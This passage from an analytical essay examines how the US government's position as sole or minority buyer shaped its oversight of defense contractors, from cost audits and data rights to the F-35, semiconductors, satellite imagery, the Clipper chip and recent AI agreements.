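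Audits of past spending come too late to help the government negotiate a price. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 therefore requires a firm negotiating a large contract without effective price competition to disclose the facts behind its price, such as suppliers' quotations and labor records. The firm must also certify that these facts are accurate, complete and current. Products also sold to the public are largely exempt.

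If the facts turn out to be wrong, the government can reduce the price afterward. Suppose a firm bases its price on an $8 million quotation for engines when it already has one for $6 million, and adds 10 percent for profit. The price is $2.2 million too high, and the government can recover that amount. The firm may still ask for any profit it likes, and the government may still agree to a bad deal. But officials at least know what the firm knew about its costs, the information Lieutenant Day said they lacked.

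Accurate figures can still mislead if a firm keeps changing how it calculates them. In the factory with $100 million of overhead, missiles might take up 40 percent of the hours but 55 percent of the floor space. By dividing overhead by floor space instead of hours, the firm could add $15 million to the government's bill without doing any more work. In 1970 Congress amended the Defense Production Act to create a board to write Cost Accounting Standards. The standards require the firms they cover to use consistent methods, and many of those firms must also describe their methods to the government in writing. If a firm changes its method for its own convenience, the government does not have to pay the extra cost.

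### Who owns the plant and the drawings

The government sometimes owned the factory. During the Second World War, it built a bomber plant at Fort Worth, Texas. Convair later used the plant and Lockheed Martin still does, but the Air Force has kept ownership. Government ownership protects the firm from the hold-up problem that Klein and colleagues describe. It also lets the government, in principle, bring in another company after a dispute with the first, though the new company would still need skilled workers and knowledge of how to build the aircraft.

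Part of that knowledge is in what procurement rules call technical data, such as drawings, material specifications and manufacturing instructions. Under the Pentagon's present rules, the government's rights depend largely on who paid for the development:

- If the government paid for all of it, it can generally use the data as it likes and give them to anyone, including a rival manufacturer.
- If the firm and the government shared the cost, the government can let another company use the data for government work but not for commercial sales. This restriction normally lasts five years.
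- If the firm paid for all of it, the government can use the data internally but usually cannot have a rival make the product from them.

The government gets wider rights to some data no matter who paid for development, including most of the data it needs to operate and maintain the product. The contract must also require the firm to deliver the data. If an official forgets to order the drawings, the government may have the right to use them but no copy.

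These rights can free the government from depending on a single seller. In the earlier radar example, the presence of a rival cut the price by $30 million. If the government owned the drawings, it might create such a rival, but it would first have to pay for the development, so the total cost could still be high.

### Clearances and foreign owners

Weapons programs also bring firms into the government's system for protecting secrets. In 1993 the government combined several agencies' arrangements into the National Industrial Security Program, which sets common rules for companies that handle classified information.

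A company may handle classified information only if the government grants it a facility clearance. A government agency, or a company that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company and show that it needs access, normally because of a contract it has won or is trying to win. The company's senior executive, its security officer, and the employees who will work with classified material also need personal clearances, which involve background investigations. Even a cleared employee may see only what the job requires.

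From then on, the company must train its staff, store material properly, watch for insiders who might leak it, and report security breaches and suspicious approaches. Government security staff visit to check how well the firm protects the government's secrets, and they can inspect safes, computer networks and visitor records in the cleared facility. They do not judge the quality of the firm's product, and they have no general right to inspect commercial work in another building.

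The clearance rules also cover who controls the company. It must tell the government about foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. If the government thinks foreign interests could gain access to secrets or disrupt classified work, it can require changes before it grants or continues the clearance.

The changes depend on how much control the foreign owners have. If a shareholder has a small stake and no right to choose a director, the board may only need to pass a formal resolution to keep that shareholder away from classified information. A foreign parent company may have to accept government-approved outside directors who are US citizens with security clearances. In the strictest arrangement, the parent hands nearly all its voting rights to such citizens and keeps little more than the financial benefits of ownership.

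A contract can give security officials the power to decide who sits on a firm's board, which is surprisingly deep control compared with an auditor's power to refuse to reimburse a dinner. A firm that refuses the officials' terms may lose its clearance and be unable to do classified work for any agency. Losing that work would ruin a missile maker but do much less harm to a company like IBM.

Secrecy law creates these duties, and the government could clear a firm that sells it nothing. Since 2015 it has had a process for clearing private operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, so that it can share intelligence about threats with them. But most firms enter the system because they want a classified contract. A firm can normally leave by giving up the work and returning the material, though the individuals who learned the secrets must still keep them.

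### Where each right comes from

One contract can cover buying a product, funding its development and handling secrets, but each gives the government different rights.

| Right | What officials can learn or do | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and acceptance tests | Set requirements and reject a product that fails | Purchase of a product |
| Milestone payments | Check that a stage is complete and withhold money | Purchase, or funding of development |
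| Resident inspection | Watch work on the government's order | Purchase of a product made to order |
| Certified cost data | See the facts behind a proposed price | Purchase without effective competition |
| Cost audit | Examine hours, wages and shared overhead | Reimbursement of costs, common in development |
| Cost Accounting Standards | Compare costs and block changes of method | Negotiated purchase or development contract |
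| Government-owned plant | Keep the plant and change its operator | Funding of production |
| Wide rights in technical data | Give the design to another manufacturer | Funding of development |
| Clearances and ownership rules | Inspect security and limit foreign control | Secrecy law, usually through a contract |

The government does not legally have to be the only buyer to have any of these rights. The Truth in Negotiations Act depends more on competition among sellers. If two firms compete for an order, officials can usually rely on the competition to keep the price down, but if there is only one firm, they ask for its records. If the government paid to develop a product, it would have the same rights in the technical data even if an airline also bought the product.

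A missile maker that objected to government auditors could not sell the missile to a less demanding customer. It also had no commercial sales from which to recover development costs, so the government usually had to pay for that work and could attach conditions to the money. The government's oversight rights came formally from contracts and statutes, but being the sole buyer helped it obtain them.

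The sources of oversight also differ in how early they let officials see a product. A buyer of a finished machine can test it when it arrives. The Air Force saw the SAGE computer while it was still a set of proposals, because the service was paying Lincoln and IBM to design it. Officials could have learned from cost records that IBM was spending more on another project, or found an unlocked safe during a clearance inspection, but neither would have given them a part in decisions about a machine that did not yet exist. For that, the Air Force had to pay for the machine's development, or IBM had to invite it in.

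## Why being the sole buyer did not guarantee control

Paying for a weapon's development gave officials an early view of it, but also tied them to the firm doing the work. By the time the weapon was ready for production, that firm was often the only one able to make it. The government then had to enforce its contractual rights against a supplier it could not easily replace.

### How competition ends

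A government has the most choice before development begins, when several firms want the contract. The winner then spends years hiring engineers, building tools and learning how to make the design work. A losing firm would have to repeat much of this before it could make the same weapon, even if its bid was nearly as good.

Suppose the winner can build a batch of missiles for $3 billion, and a rival could do so for the same amount after spending $2 billion to catch up. If the government wants only one batch, it saves money by staying with the winner at any price below $5 billion. If it wants ten batches, it can spread the $2 billion over all of them, so the winner cannot charge much more than $3.2 billion for each. In both cases, the money the government has already spent on development does not help it bargain, because it cannot get the money back. The market had one buyer and several sellers,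 but it is now a bilateral monopoly, with one buyer and one seller. The firm also depends on the government, since its tools and trained staff are worth little to anyone else.

Analysts at IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, describe how firms may compete only for the development contract, perhaps many years before the government negotiates the price of the finished weapons. The winner can then earn more than it needs to cover its costs and make a competitive return on its capital. The analysts stress that this can happen without either side doing anything improper.

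Buying a major weapon typically costs about five times as much as developing it, according to McNicol. If firms compete only to develop it, the government spends roughly five-sixths of the money after the competition is over. Firms know this when they bid, so one may offer to develop the weapon at a loss, expecting to recover the loss on production. A government that picks the cheapest bid then saves money on development, where it spends least.

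### What firms know about their own costs

The classic study of the outcomes of such programs is *The weapons acquisition process* (1962), by the economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer, who drew on detailed histories of twelve weapons programs and seven commercial product developments. They found that the weapons programs that fell furthest behind schedule tended to have the largest cost overruns. Williamson, reviewing this early research, gives the correlation between the two as 0.57, which means that differences in delay statistically account for roughly a third of the variation in overruns.

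The correlation between delay and cost does not show which caused the other. A technical problem can make a weapon both late and expensive, and a government that stretches out a program to save money this year may pay more in total.

A typical program in the 1970s also cost about 20 percent more and took just over 10 percent longer than planned, although it generally met its performance goals. A study of 269 completed contracts found no fall in the average overrun after a presidential commission proposed reforms in 1986.

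A program can run over budget without the firm taking advantage of the government, since nobody knows at the start exactly what a new weapon will cost. *Defense Weapons Systems Acquisition*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists overly optimistic estimates of cost and schedule among the recurring problems. Officials who want a program approved have as much reason as the contractor to keep the first estimate low.

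Rogerson (1994), in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process*, treats defense buying as a set of incentive problems, some between the government and firms and others within the government. The problems with firms arise largely because a firm knows better than officials how cheaply it could build a weapon and how hard its engineers are trying. An audit can show what the firm spent, but not whether it needed to spend that much.

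Auditing can even weaken a firm's incentive to cut costs. Suppose a firm makes 100 missiles a year at a cost of $1 million each, and the government sets each year's price at the previous year's audited cost plus 10 percent. The firm finds a way to save $50,000 per missile. It keeps the full $5 million in the first year, but in each later year its profit is $500,000 lower than it would have been, because the 10 percent is calculated on a lower cost. Over five years, the firm gains $3 million and the government saves $22 million. If the firm has to pay $4 million for the engineering, it will not make the change.

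Officials could let the firm keep its savings for longer, but they would then be paying a price their own auditors knew was too high, which would be hard to defend to Congress.

A contractor in a dispute with one part of the government may also have allies in another, because officials have different interests. A military service may want the best possible aircraft while budget officials want a cheaper one, and a manager who reports bad news puts his own program at risk.

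### The "Last Supper"

On July 21, 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, hosted a dinner at the Pentagon for representatives of the major defense contractors. The Cold War was over, and they expected budget cuts to leave only a few firms in each part of the industry. They indicated that the government would not block mergers. Norman Augustine, the head of the contractor Martin Marietta, attended and named the dinner the "Last Supper."

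By 1997, 51 major contractors had become five: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. Firms had already started buying each other before the dinner, so it was not the only cause. The officials had a reasonable case for mergers. Defense spending fell by about 15 percent between 1991 and 1996, and firms with half-empty factories would have spread their overhead over fewer orders, so the government would have paid more for each weapon.

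The dinner showed how much power a sole buyer can have over an industry, but the mergers reduced the government's power. If four firms can build a fighter, officials can drop one that resists their terms and still hold a competition, but if only two can, dropping one leaves the other without a rival. A dispute with a merged firm is also riskier, because the company that is late with a fighter may also be building the government's missiles and satellites.

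The fall from 51 to five covers the whole industry, so we cannot infer from it how many rivals remained for any one weapon. The government could also still stop a merger. In 1997, Lockheed Martin announced plans to buy Northrop Grumman, which would have given the combined company a quarter of the Pentagon's procurement budget. The government blocked the deal the next year. Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in the cost of large weapons after the mergers, which is another reason not to exaggerate the damage. Still, a government needs alternative suppliers for more than a low price, because it can more easily insist on an audit or a set of drawings if it can take its business elsewhere.

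### Spare parts with one maker

TransDigm buys firms that make specialized aircraft parts, preferably parts that nobody else makes. The DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed 153 of its contracts, covering 107 parts, in *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021). TransDigm was the only manufacturer of 94 of those parts.

Purchasing officers asked TransDigm for cost data on 26 parts, and it supplied data for two. Nearly all its Pentagon contracts were too small for the Truth in Negotiations Act to require certified figures, and no other rule compelled it to answer. When the inspector general's auditors asked, the company gave them data for 152 of the 153 contracts. The inspector general could subpoena records and was acting at the request of Congress. A purchasing officer could only threaten not to buy the part, which might leave an aircraft idle.

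The auditors treated any profit above 15 percent as excessive and found at least $20.8 million in excess profit. That was more than half of the $38.3 million TransDigm had collected on the contracts, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm*.

The auditors also compared prices before and after TransDigm bought the firms that made the parts. Of the 46 parts with enough purchase history, 44 immediately became more expensive. The price of a battery charger had risen an average of 2.3 percent a year, then rose 60.4 percent in a single year when TransDigm took over. The auditors did not adjust these comparisons for other influences such as the cost of materials.

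Roll Call's *Defense contractor gouged taxpayers, says Pentagon auditor* (2021) reports that TransDigm accused the auditors of using "arbitrary standards." The company has a point about the 15 percent limit, which the auditors took from a rule for research contracts, though their sample included none. But the choice of limit makes little difference here. The auditors' figures imply that the parts cost roughly $15 million to make, so even a 30 percent profit would leave an excess of about $18 million.

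The company also told the auditors that it charges what customers are willing to pay and that its net profit averaged 15.9 percent of sales between 2016 and 2020. That average covers the whole company, so it does not show whether the price of a particular part was reasonable.

An earlier audit found that both TransDigm and the purchasing officers had complied with the pricing law, according to Inside Government Contracts' *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019). TransDigm then voluntarily refunded $16.1 million. After the later audit, the Pentagon agreed to ask for another voluntary refund, and two members of Congress, Maloney and Grassley (2022), wrote to the company about repayment.

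The TransDigm case is better evidence of a sole seller's power than of a sole buyer's weakness, because direct sales to the Pentagon made up around 10 percent of revenue or less for 13 of the 19 TransDigm businesses in the audit. The C-17, a military transport aircraft made by Boeing, comes closer to a sole-buyer case. Federal News Network's *New bipartisan bill cracks down on contractor price gouging* (2025) describes a separate audit, which found that the Air Force had paid more than 80 times the commercial price for a C-17 soap dispenser. Boeing replied that the auditors had compared the dispenser with basic commercial items that would not qualify for use on the aircraft. For more than half of the parts in that audit, the auditors could not tell whether the price was fair because the Air Force had not kept records of past costs.

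Congress has since reduced the cost information that firms must provide. For contracts signed after June 30, 2026, firms must certify their cost data only above $10 million, up from $2.5 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). The higher threshold saves both sides paperwork, and officials can still ask for uncertified data, as they could when buying from TransDigm. But after Congress raised the threshold from $750,000 to $2 million in 2018, officials had less information in negotiations, especially when there was only one seller, according to a Pentagon auditor's testimony reported in Roll Call's *Contractors' excess profits reignite debate on Pentagon oversight* (2022).

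### A fighter the Pentagon cannot fully repair

The F-35 fighter is a better test of what a dominant buyer can achieve. The Pentagon runs the program, operates more than 800 of the aircraft and plans to buy about 1,700 more. Allied governments fly the F-35 too, but Lockheed Martin has no commercial customers for it.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal year 2021, but 44 percent of the time in 2025. The causes include shortages of spare parts, slow repairs, corrosion and late software. The military has also long lacked some of the technical data it needs to do repairs itself.

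GAO warned in 2014 that if the program did not work out early which data it needed, the data might later be unavailable or too expensive. The Pentagon agreed to write a strategy but had not finished it by 2026. In 2023, program officials told GAO that many projects to improve maintenance had never started because suppliers charged too much for the data or negotiations took too long. That year, military repair depots could fix only 44 of the aircraft's 68 core components, and Air & Space Forces Magazine lists missing data as one of the reasons. In 2025, GAO found that mechanics could not repair some corrosion without a contractor's help.

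The government would probably have paid least for the data if it had ordered them while firms were still competing to build the aircraft. Once the military depends on the fighter, the owner of the data can ask for a price based on what the military would lose without the data.

Officials did not always think they would need such data. From 2001, the Pentagon preferred to pay contractors to keep equipment working rather than buy parts and do the repairs itself, so it seemed to matter little who owned the drawings. One result, shown in the inspector general's TransDigm audit, was that the agency buying the 107 parts did not know who owned the data rights for 62 of them. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) finds that weapons programs still do not always plan properly for the rights they need.

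The Pentagon also has trouble keeping track of F-35 parts. It owns about 26 million of them, worth around $31 billion, according to GAO's *F-35 Program* (November 2026). Cook (2026) reports in *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B* that about 17,000 parts worth $1.3 billion were missing from the Pentagon's property system. The main contractors typically had their own records of these parts, though GAO warned that those might also be wrong or incomplete. The F-35 contract already required the contractor to report the government property it held, but the program office did not enforce this.

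Financial incentives have not solved the readiness problem either. The Navy had used incentive fees on Poseidon to steer engineers toward technical performance, but between 2020 and 2023 the F-35 program paid some of its fees for readiness levels below what its customers, the military services, required.

In October 2026, the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin agreed on a framework for buying at least 850 more F-35s over ten years, according to the Russian-language news site The Insider. In return, Lockheed Martin would invest at least $7 billion of its own money in the program. Congress still has to approve and fund the agreement. Such a long commitment protects the firm's investment, but it makes any government threat to stop buying less believable.

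### What the sole buyer could still do

A sole buyer that did not get what it wanted could still audit the firm, inspect its security and see designs early, which ordinary customers cannot do. Some of the F-35's troubles arose because officials failed to order data or enforce a clause. A more careful buyer could have avoided them without new legal powers.

The government could also cancel a program or slow it down, as the Air Force did when it limited deliveries of SAGE computers. If no other customer could buy the weapon, cancellation would normally end the work.

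The threat to cancel a weapon is weak when the government needs it. The Pentagon is already retiring older fighters to make room for the F-35, so canceling the program would leave the military short of aircraft. Being the sole buyer therefore made it easier for the government to stop a weapon it didn't want than to get good terms on one it needed.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Officials used these rights mainly to find out whether a weapon would work, what it would cost and whether its secrets were safe. When GAO reviewed major weapons programs around 1970, it examined the need for each system, its feasibility and performance, and the reasons for changes in cost and schedule. The inspector general's TransDigm audit covers prices, and GAO's recent F-35 work covers readiness and money.

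A military buyer has good reasons to prevent some kinds of harm. A missile that explodes in its silo could kill the crew and destroy the government's property, so officials will want safety requirements in the specification and tests to check that the missile meets them. A right to inspect the missile can then also protect people living nearby.

The buyer has less reason to look for harm that does not affect the weapon. Suppose a missile plant leaks cleaning solvent into the groundwater. The missiles still arrive on time and pass their tests, and no secrets escape. A resident inspector might notice the leak, but his job is to check the missiles. If the government reimburses the firm's costs, it may also have to pay for the repair, so being the sole buyer gives it a financial reason to leave the problem alone.

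Officials normally decide whether to build the weapon at all before they sign a contract, which then helps them get what they decided to buy. If they have misjudged the danger to the public, better access to the plant may only help them build the weapon faster. Residents who object to the weapon have to persuade Congress or the military, while those worried about the groundwater need a law that applies to the plant regardless of who buys its products.

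## How commercial markets shrank the government's share

The US government remained the only domestic customer for its missiles, but other buyers soon wanted some of the parts inside them. One of these parts was the integrated circuit, or chip, which puts many transistors and other electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. In 1962 the government bought practically every chip that American firms shipped, but in 1968 it bought little more than a third of them by value.

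### From sole buyer to minority customer

The economist John Tilton published the figures in 1971. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the government and the chip industry, reproduces them. The figures cover purchases by the Pentagon, NASA and three other agencies.

| Year | Total US shipments ($ million) | To the government ($ million) | To other customers ($ million) | Government share |
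|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Tilton estimated the government's purchases for the first three years, so the percentages for those years are approximate. The government's share shrank even though its purchases grew almost thirtyfold, because other customers' purchases grew much faster.

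For semiconductor devices of all kinds, including single transistors, the government's share fell from 48 percent in 1960 to 25 percent in 1968 and 6 percent in 1973, then recovered to 12 percent in 1977. By the mid-1980s, the military accounted for about 7 percent of sales by American chipmakers. That estimate leaves out chips that companies such as IBM made for their own computers, so the military's share of all production was probably lower.

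### How the first orders created a market

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working chip in 1958 without government money, although he knew that the armed services wanted smaller electronics. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then found a practical way to manufacture chips. At the time, the services were funding their own approaches to miniaturization, including a $26 million Army program, and the chip did not fit any of them.

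The military had good reason to buy semiconductors. A 1952 study found that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of trouble with vacuum tubes. In the middle and late 1950s, military customers paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private ones did. IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, but it decided against using integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. These two programs drove the market through 1964, according to History of Computer Communications.

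Large orders mattered because chipmakers' costs fell steeply as they gained experience. Suppose a chip costs $50 to make once a firm has made 10,000 of them, and the cost falls by 25 percent each time total output doubles. By the time the firm has made 320,000, a chip costs about $12. An office-equipment company willing to pay $15 per chip would not have bought any at first, but it now becomes a customer, and its orders reduce the cost further.

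The government also paid firms as their work progressed, which reduced the risk of entering the business. It wanted a second source for each chip, so firms passed manufacturing knowledge to one another. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce wrote that an initial $2 million of government money led to about $100 million of research and development. He also wrote that the military gave suppliers a ready market and a reason to finish the work.

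Chips might have found a commercial market without this help. Slomovic considers the possibility that government spending sped up the industry's development by only a few years, since telephone exchanges and computers would eventually have needed smaller and more reliable parts. Either way, the government's early purchases gave it no way to keep the cheaper chips for itself.

### An expensive attempt to catch up

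Commercial customers wanted large numbers of cheap chips. The military wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and it expected each design to remain available for as long as the weapon that used it was in service. Its orders also varied unpredictably. Chipmakers concentrated on the larger commercial market, and by the late 1970s the chips in military systems were well behind the best commercial ones.

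In 1979 the Pentagon responded by starting the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program. The first phase aimed for a fivefold improvement on the best chips then in laboratories, and the second for a further twentyfold improvement. Slomovic reports that the expected cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. GAO (1985) found significant delays in the first phase and traced cost increases to the program's growing scope.

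The Pentagon preferred to give the contracts to makers of military systems and encouraged them to work with commercial chip companies. It also restricted exports, publication and commercial use because it feared the Soviet Union would copy the results. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, citing possible security restrictions. Firms had worried about such restrictions since the invention of the transistor. Bell Labs, which had invented it with its own money, told the military about it only a week before the public, for fear that officials would classify it.

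The firms that did take part invested about $300 million of their own money. They wanted to sell the technology commercially and keep it from their rivals, while the Pentagon wanted to limit commercial sales and share the technology among defense contractors. IBM protected its position by combining the program's technology with its own technology, which the Pentagon could not force it to share.

By the spring of 1988, only one weapon, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving circuit cards with chips from the Department of Defense's Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program. Managers of other programs thought the chips were expensive and unproven. Intel, meanwhile, was preparing to release a commercial processor with more than a million transistors. The program office's final report, *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), describes the technology more favorably, as spreading steadily into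 military and commercial products. Even by that account, some of the strongest commercial firms would not accept the Pentagon's restrictions in return for the program's money.

In 1987 the government also began to help fund commercial chipmaking directly, through SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies facing Japanese competition. Slomovic puts the government's contribution at $100 million a year and the companies' at $150 million, which made the government a minority partner in the research as well as a minority customer. Some officials worried that the consortium's chips would not meet military specifications.

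### Buying on commercial terms

William Perry, who had co-hosted the "Last Supper" as deputy defense secretary, was running the Pentagon by 1994 and decided that it should act more like other customers. In his June 29 memorandum, *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994), he told buyers to specify what a product must do and leave the detailed design to the firm. They could use a military specification only "as a last resort," normally with a waiver.

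The Pentagon set out to eliminate more than 30,000 of these specifications and expected to save nearly $1 billion a year, according to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996). Perry told the magazine that "we cannot afford the cost of a separate defense industrial sector." He also argued that the specifications had isolated defense firms from the rest of American business and left weapons with older technology than commercial products had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*. There was reason to doubt that the order would change much, because the Pentagon had been trying to cut military specifications for more than twenty years with only modest success, according to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994).

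Perry's memorandum also ordered the services to "reduce direct Government oversight." They were to replace much government testing and inspection with firms' own process controls and commercial standards. Officials therefore chose to give up some oversight of products where they could still have insisted on it.

Congress also changed the law. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, passed in October 1994, directed agencies to prefer commercial items, which are products also sold to the public, and exempted those items from many procurement requirements. The broad definition covered any product "of a type" that private customers used, including products that a firm had offered for sale but not yet sold and products with minor changes made for the government. Another law in 1996 widened the exemptions from cost reporting.

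An "other transaction" goes further. It is an agreement that is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant, so most procurement rules do not apply to it. NASA has had the power to make such agreements since 1958. Congress gave that power to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for research in 1989 and for prototypes in 1993, then to the military services in 1996. Since 2015, a successful prototype agreement has been able to lead to a production order without a new competition if firms competed for the original agreement. The Pentagon later used this route to buy AI.

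The main differences from an ordinary weapons contract are as follows.

| Government right | Negotiated weapons contract | Commercial item | "Other transaction" for a prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified cost data | Required for large contracts without competition | Exempt | Exempt, but officials can negotiate for cost information |
| Cost Accounting Standards | Apply to many large contracts | Exempt | Exempt |
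| Audit of costs | Standard when the government reimburses costs | Rare, because the price is usually fixed | Depends largely on the agreement |
| Inspection during manufacture | Standard for goods made to order | Only if commercial customers normally have it | Negotiable |
| Technical data | Depends largely on who paid for development | Usually what the firm gives other customers | Negotiable |

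### Whether the trade was worth it

The trade makes most sense when a product has a real commercial market. If thousands of businesses pay $1,000 for a computer, officials can be fairly confident that $1,000 is a reasonable price without auditing the factory. A firm that has never done defense work may also lack an accounting system that meets the government's rules. Creating one for a customer that provides 2 percent of its sales could cost more than those sales are worth.

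The government probably gave up little usable leverage over chipmakers. Its share of the market had fallen to a few percent, and companies such as Intel had already shown that they would rather lose its orders than accept its restrictions.

The argument for buying on commercial terms is weaker when there is no commercial market to set the price. In the 1990s the Air Force began buying the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, as a commercial item, although no private customer was flying one. The definition of a commercial item was broad enough for the plane to avoid rules that Congress had relaxed for products with many kinds of customers. Critics in Congress objected that officials had given up the cost information they needed, and in 2006 the Air Force switched to an ordinary contract.

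Other transactions give officials more freedom to decide whether an audit or a set of drawings is worth paying for. But officials have to remember to ask, and they need some bargaining power to get what they want. The F-35 program shows how costly it can be to leave technical data for later. An agency that uses an other transaction to attract a reluctant company is also in a weak position to demand the terms that made the company reluctant.

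### Buying every picture of a war

In October 2001, just after the United States began bombing Afghanistan, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to images of the country taken by Ikonos, a commercial satellite that could show objects about one meter across. The agency paid Space Imaging, the satellite's owner, $1,912,500 a month, according to Aviation Week's *Shutter Control*. According to AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, it also paid $20 for each square kilometer of images, and Space Imaging agreed not to give or sell the pictures to anyone else.

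A Pentagon spokeswoman said the exclusive deal was meant to help the military campaign succeed, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Enemies could have used detailed pictures to find troops. Critics saw the deal as disguised censorship that would keep journalists from checking reports of civilian deaths. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* calls it "preclusive buying," or buying something to keep others from having it. The United States had bought tungsten to keep it from Nazi Germany in the same way.

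Under a 1994 presidential directive, the government could already use commercial satellites' licenses to restrict what they observed, a power known as shutter control. But broadcasters had promised to challenge it in court the first time officials used it. The government avoided that challenge by paying for the images instead (Rowberg, 2002, *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*), an arrangement UPI (2001) called "checkbook shutter control."

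Rowberg describes a weak industry in which no satellite owner was profitable and the US government was the largest customer. Estimates of the industry's worldwide annual revenue ranged from $300 million to $2 billion. Two months of the exclusive fee came to about $3.8 million, or a little over 1 percent of the lowest estimate. The government needed to buy only one satellite's images of one region, and no other company sold images as sharp when the deal began.

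Even so, the government had help keeping other images off the market. France barred Spot Image from selling its less detailed images of Afghanistan, according to FlightGlobal. A partly Israeli company still sold images from its own satellite about two weeks after taking them. On October 18 an American rival, DigitalGlobe, launched a satellite that could take sharper images than Ikonos. If the government had needed secrecy for several years of war, it would have had to make deals with more and more companies.

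The purchase only delayed publication. The mapping agency let the contract expire on December 5, according to *News briefs* (2002). By late February 2002, Space Imaging was selling the withheld pictures to anyone, the Federation of American Scientists (2002) reported.

The deal is also a doubtful example of leverage. Space Imaging says it started the talks, and its representative called the agreement a sound business transaction. The company may have known that officials could try shutter control if it refused, but there is no sign that they threatened to. The government seems to have got what it wanted by making the deal profitable for the company.

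The 2026 war with Iran is a closer test of whether a large customer can get images withheld without buying them all. In March, Planet Labs and Vantor, two American satellite companies with federal contracts, restricted their images of the region. Both said no government had ordered them to, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, Planet Labs told customers it would withhold images indefinitely at the US government's request, Space.com reported in *'It probably will start a precedent'*. By November the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), a summary of a New York Times video.

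Ollie Ballinger, a satellite imagery researcher, says in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) that satellite image companies are very sensitive to pressure from Washington because the US government is their main customer. That is plausible, though they may also comply because they depend on government licenses and don't want to endanger soldiers. Ballinger adds that Iran can still get images from Chinese satellites. Washington's request to restrict images may therefore have done more to limit what journalists could see than to hide American forces from Iran.

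### A chip that other customers did not want

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had designed it so that the police could decrypt the calls. Each chip had its own secret key. The government would split the key in two and give the halves to separate agencies, which would release them to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap.

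Officials wanted businesses and citizens to have strong encryption, but they feared that it would make court-approved wiretaps useless against criminals and terrorists. In 1994 the government adopted the Clipper chip as a voluntary standard, hoping that its own purchases would lower the price and make the chip a common choice. AT&T agreed to put Clipper in a device that encrypted calls, and the Justice Department ordered thousands of the devices.

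Few private customers followed. Many people were unwilling to let the government hold their keys or to trust a secret encryption method that outside experts could not fully examine. American firms expected foreign customers to reject equipment whose keys the U.S. government held. Anyone, including criminals, could instead choose alternatives such as free encryption software or the versions of its device that AT&T sold without Clipper.

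The Clipper chip also had a technical weakness. With each call, it sent the information investigators needed to find the key, and the receiving chip checked this information with a 16-bit code. A 16-bit code has 65,536 possible values, so about one in 65,536 random guesses would pass. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep guessing until a false version passed, then use the encryption while shutting investigators out. Clipper was already unpopular by then, so the weakness was probably not the main reason it failed. By 1996 officials had moved on to other proposals for access to keys.

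An order for thousands of devices was large for a new product, and it was enough to get the device made. But the country had more than 100 million telephone lines, so the order was too small to make other people use the device.

### A special version for the government

A firm with many customers can often give the government what it wants without changing what it sells to everyone else. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 1,000 a year from private customers, and the government offers an order worth 10 in profit if the product has a certain feature. Making a separate government version costs 4, so the firm gains 6. If it put the feature in every copy and lost 3 percent of its private profit, it would gain 10 but lose 30, so it will make the separate version.

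The government could insist that the firm put the feature in every copy. The firm would then refuse an order worth 10 but accept one worth 50, because it would gain 20 overall. If private customers liked the feature, the firm would include it in every copy even for a small order.

This explains why the early chip orders had so much influence. The government was nearly the whole market, and other customers later wanted the smaller, more reliable circuits it had paid for. With VHSIC, other customers wanted faster chips but not the Pentagon's restrictions, so firms could develop similar technology without those restrictions. With Clipper, the government's order was small, and many private customers disliked one of the chip's features.

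The Afghan images were different because the government wanted to keep a product from other customers, not spread it among them. Newspapers wanted the pictures too, but that did not matter as long as the government could buy all of them. Keeping software from other customers would be much harder, because a firm that sells a copy to one customer can still sell copies to others.

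## What the government gets as a small customer of AI firms

The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were each worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon did not promise to spend the full amount. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026).

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express. The full $200 million is about 1.2 percent of that, or roughly 26 hours of revenue. Since the agreement covers two years, a fairer comparison is with two years of revenue at the same rate, of which $200 million is about 0.15 percent.

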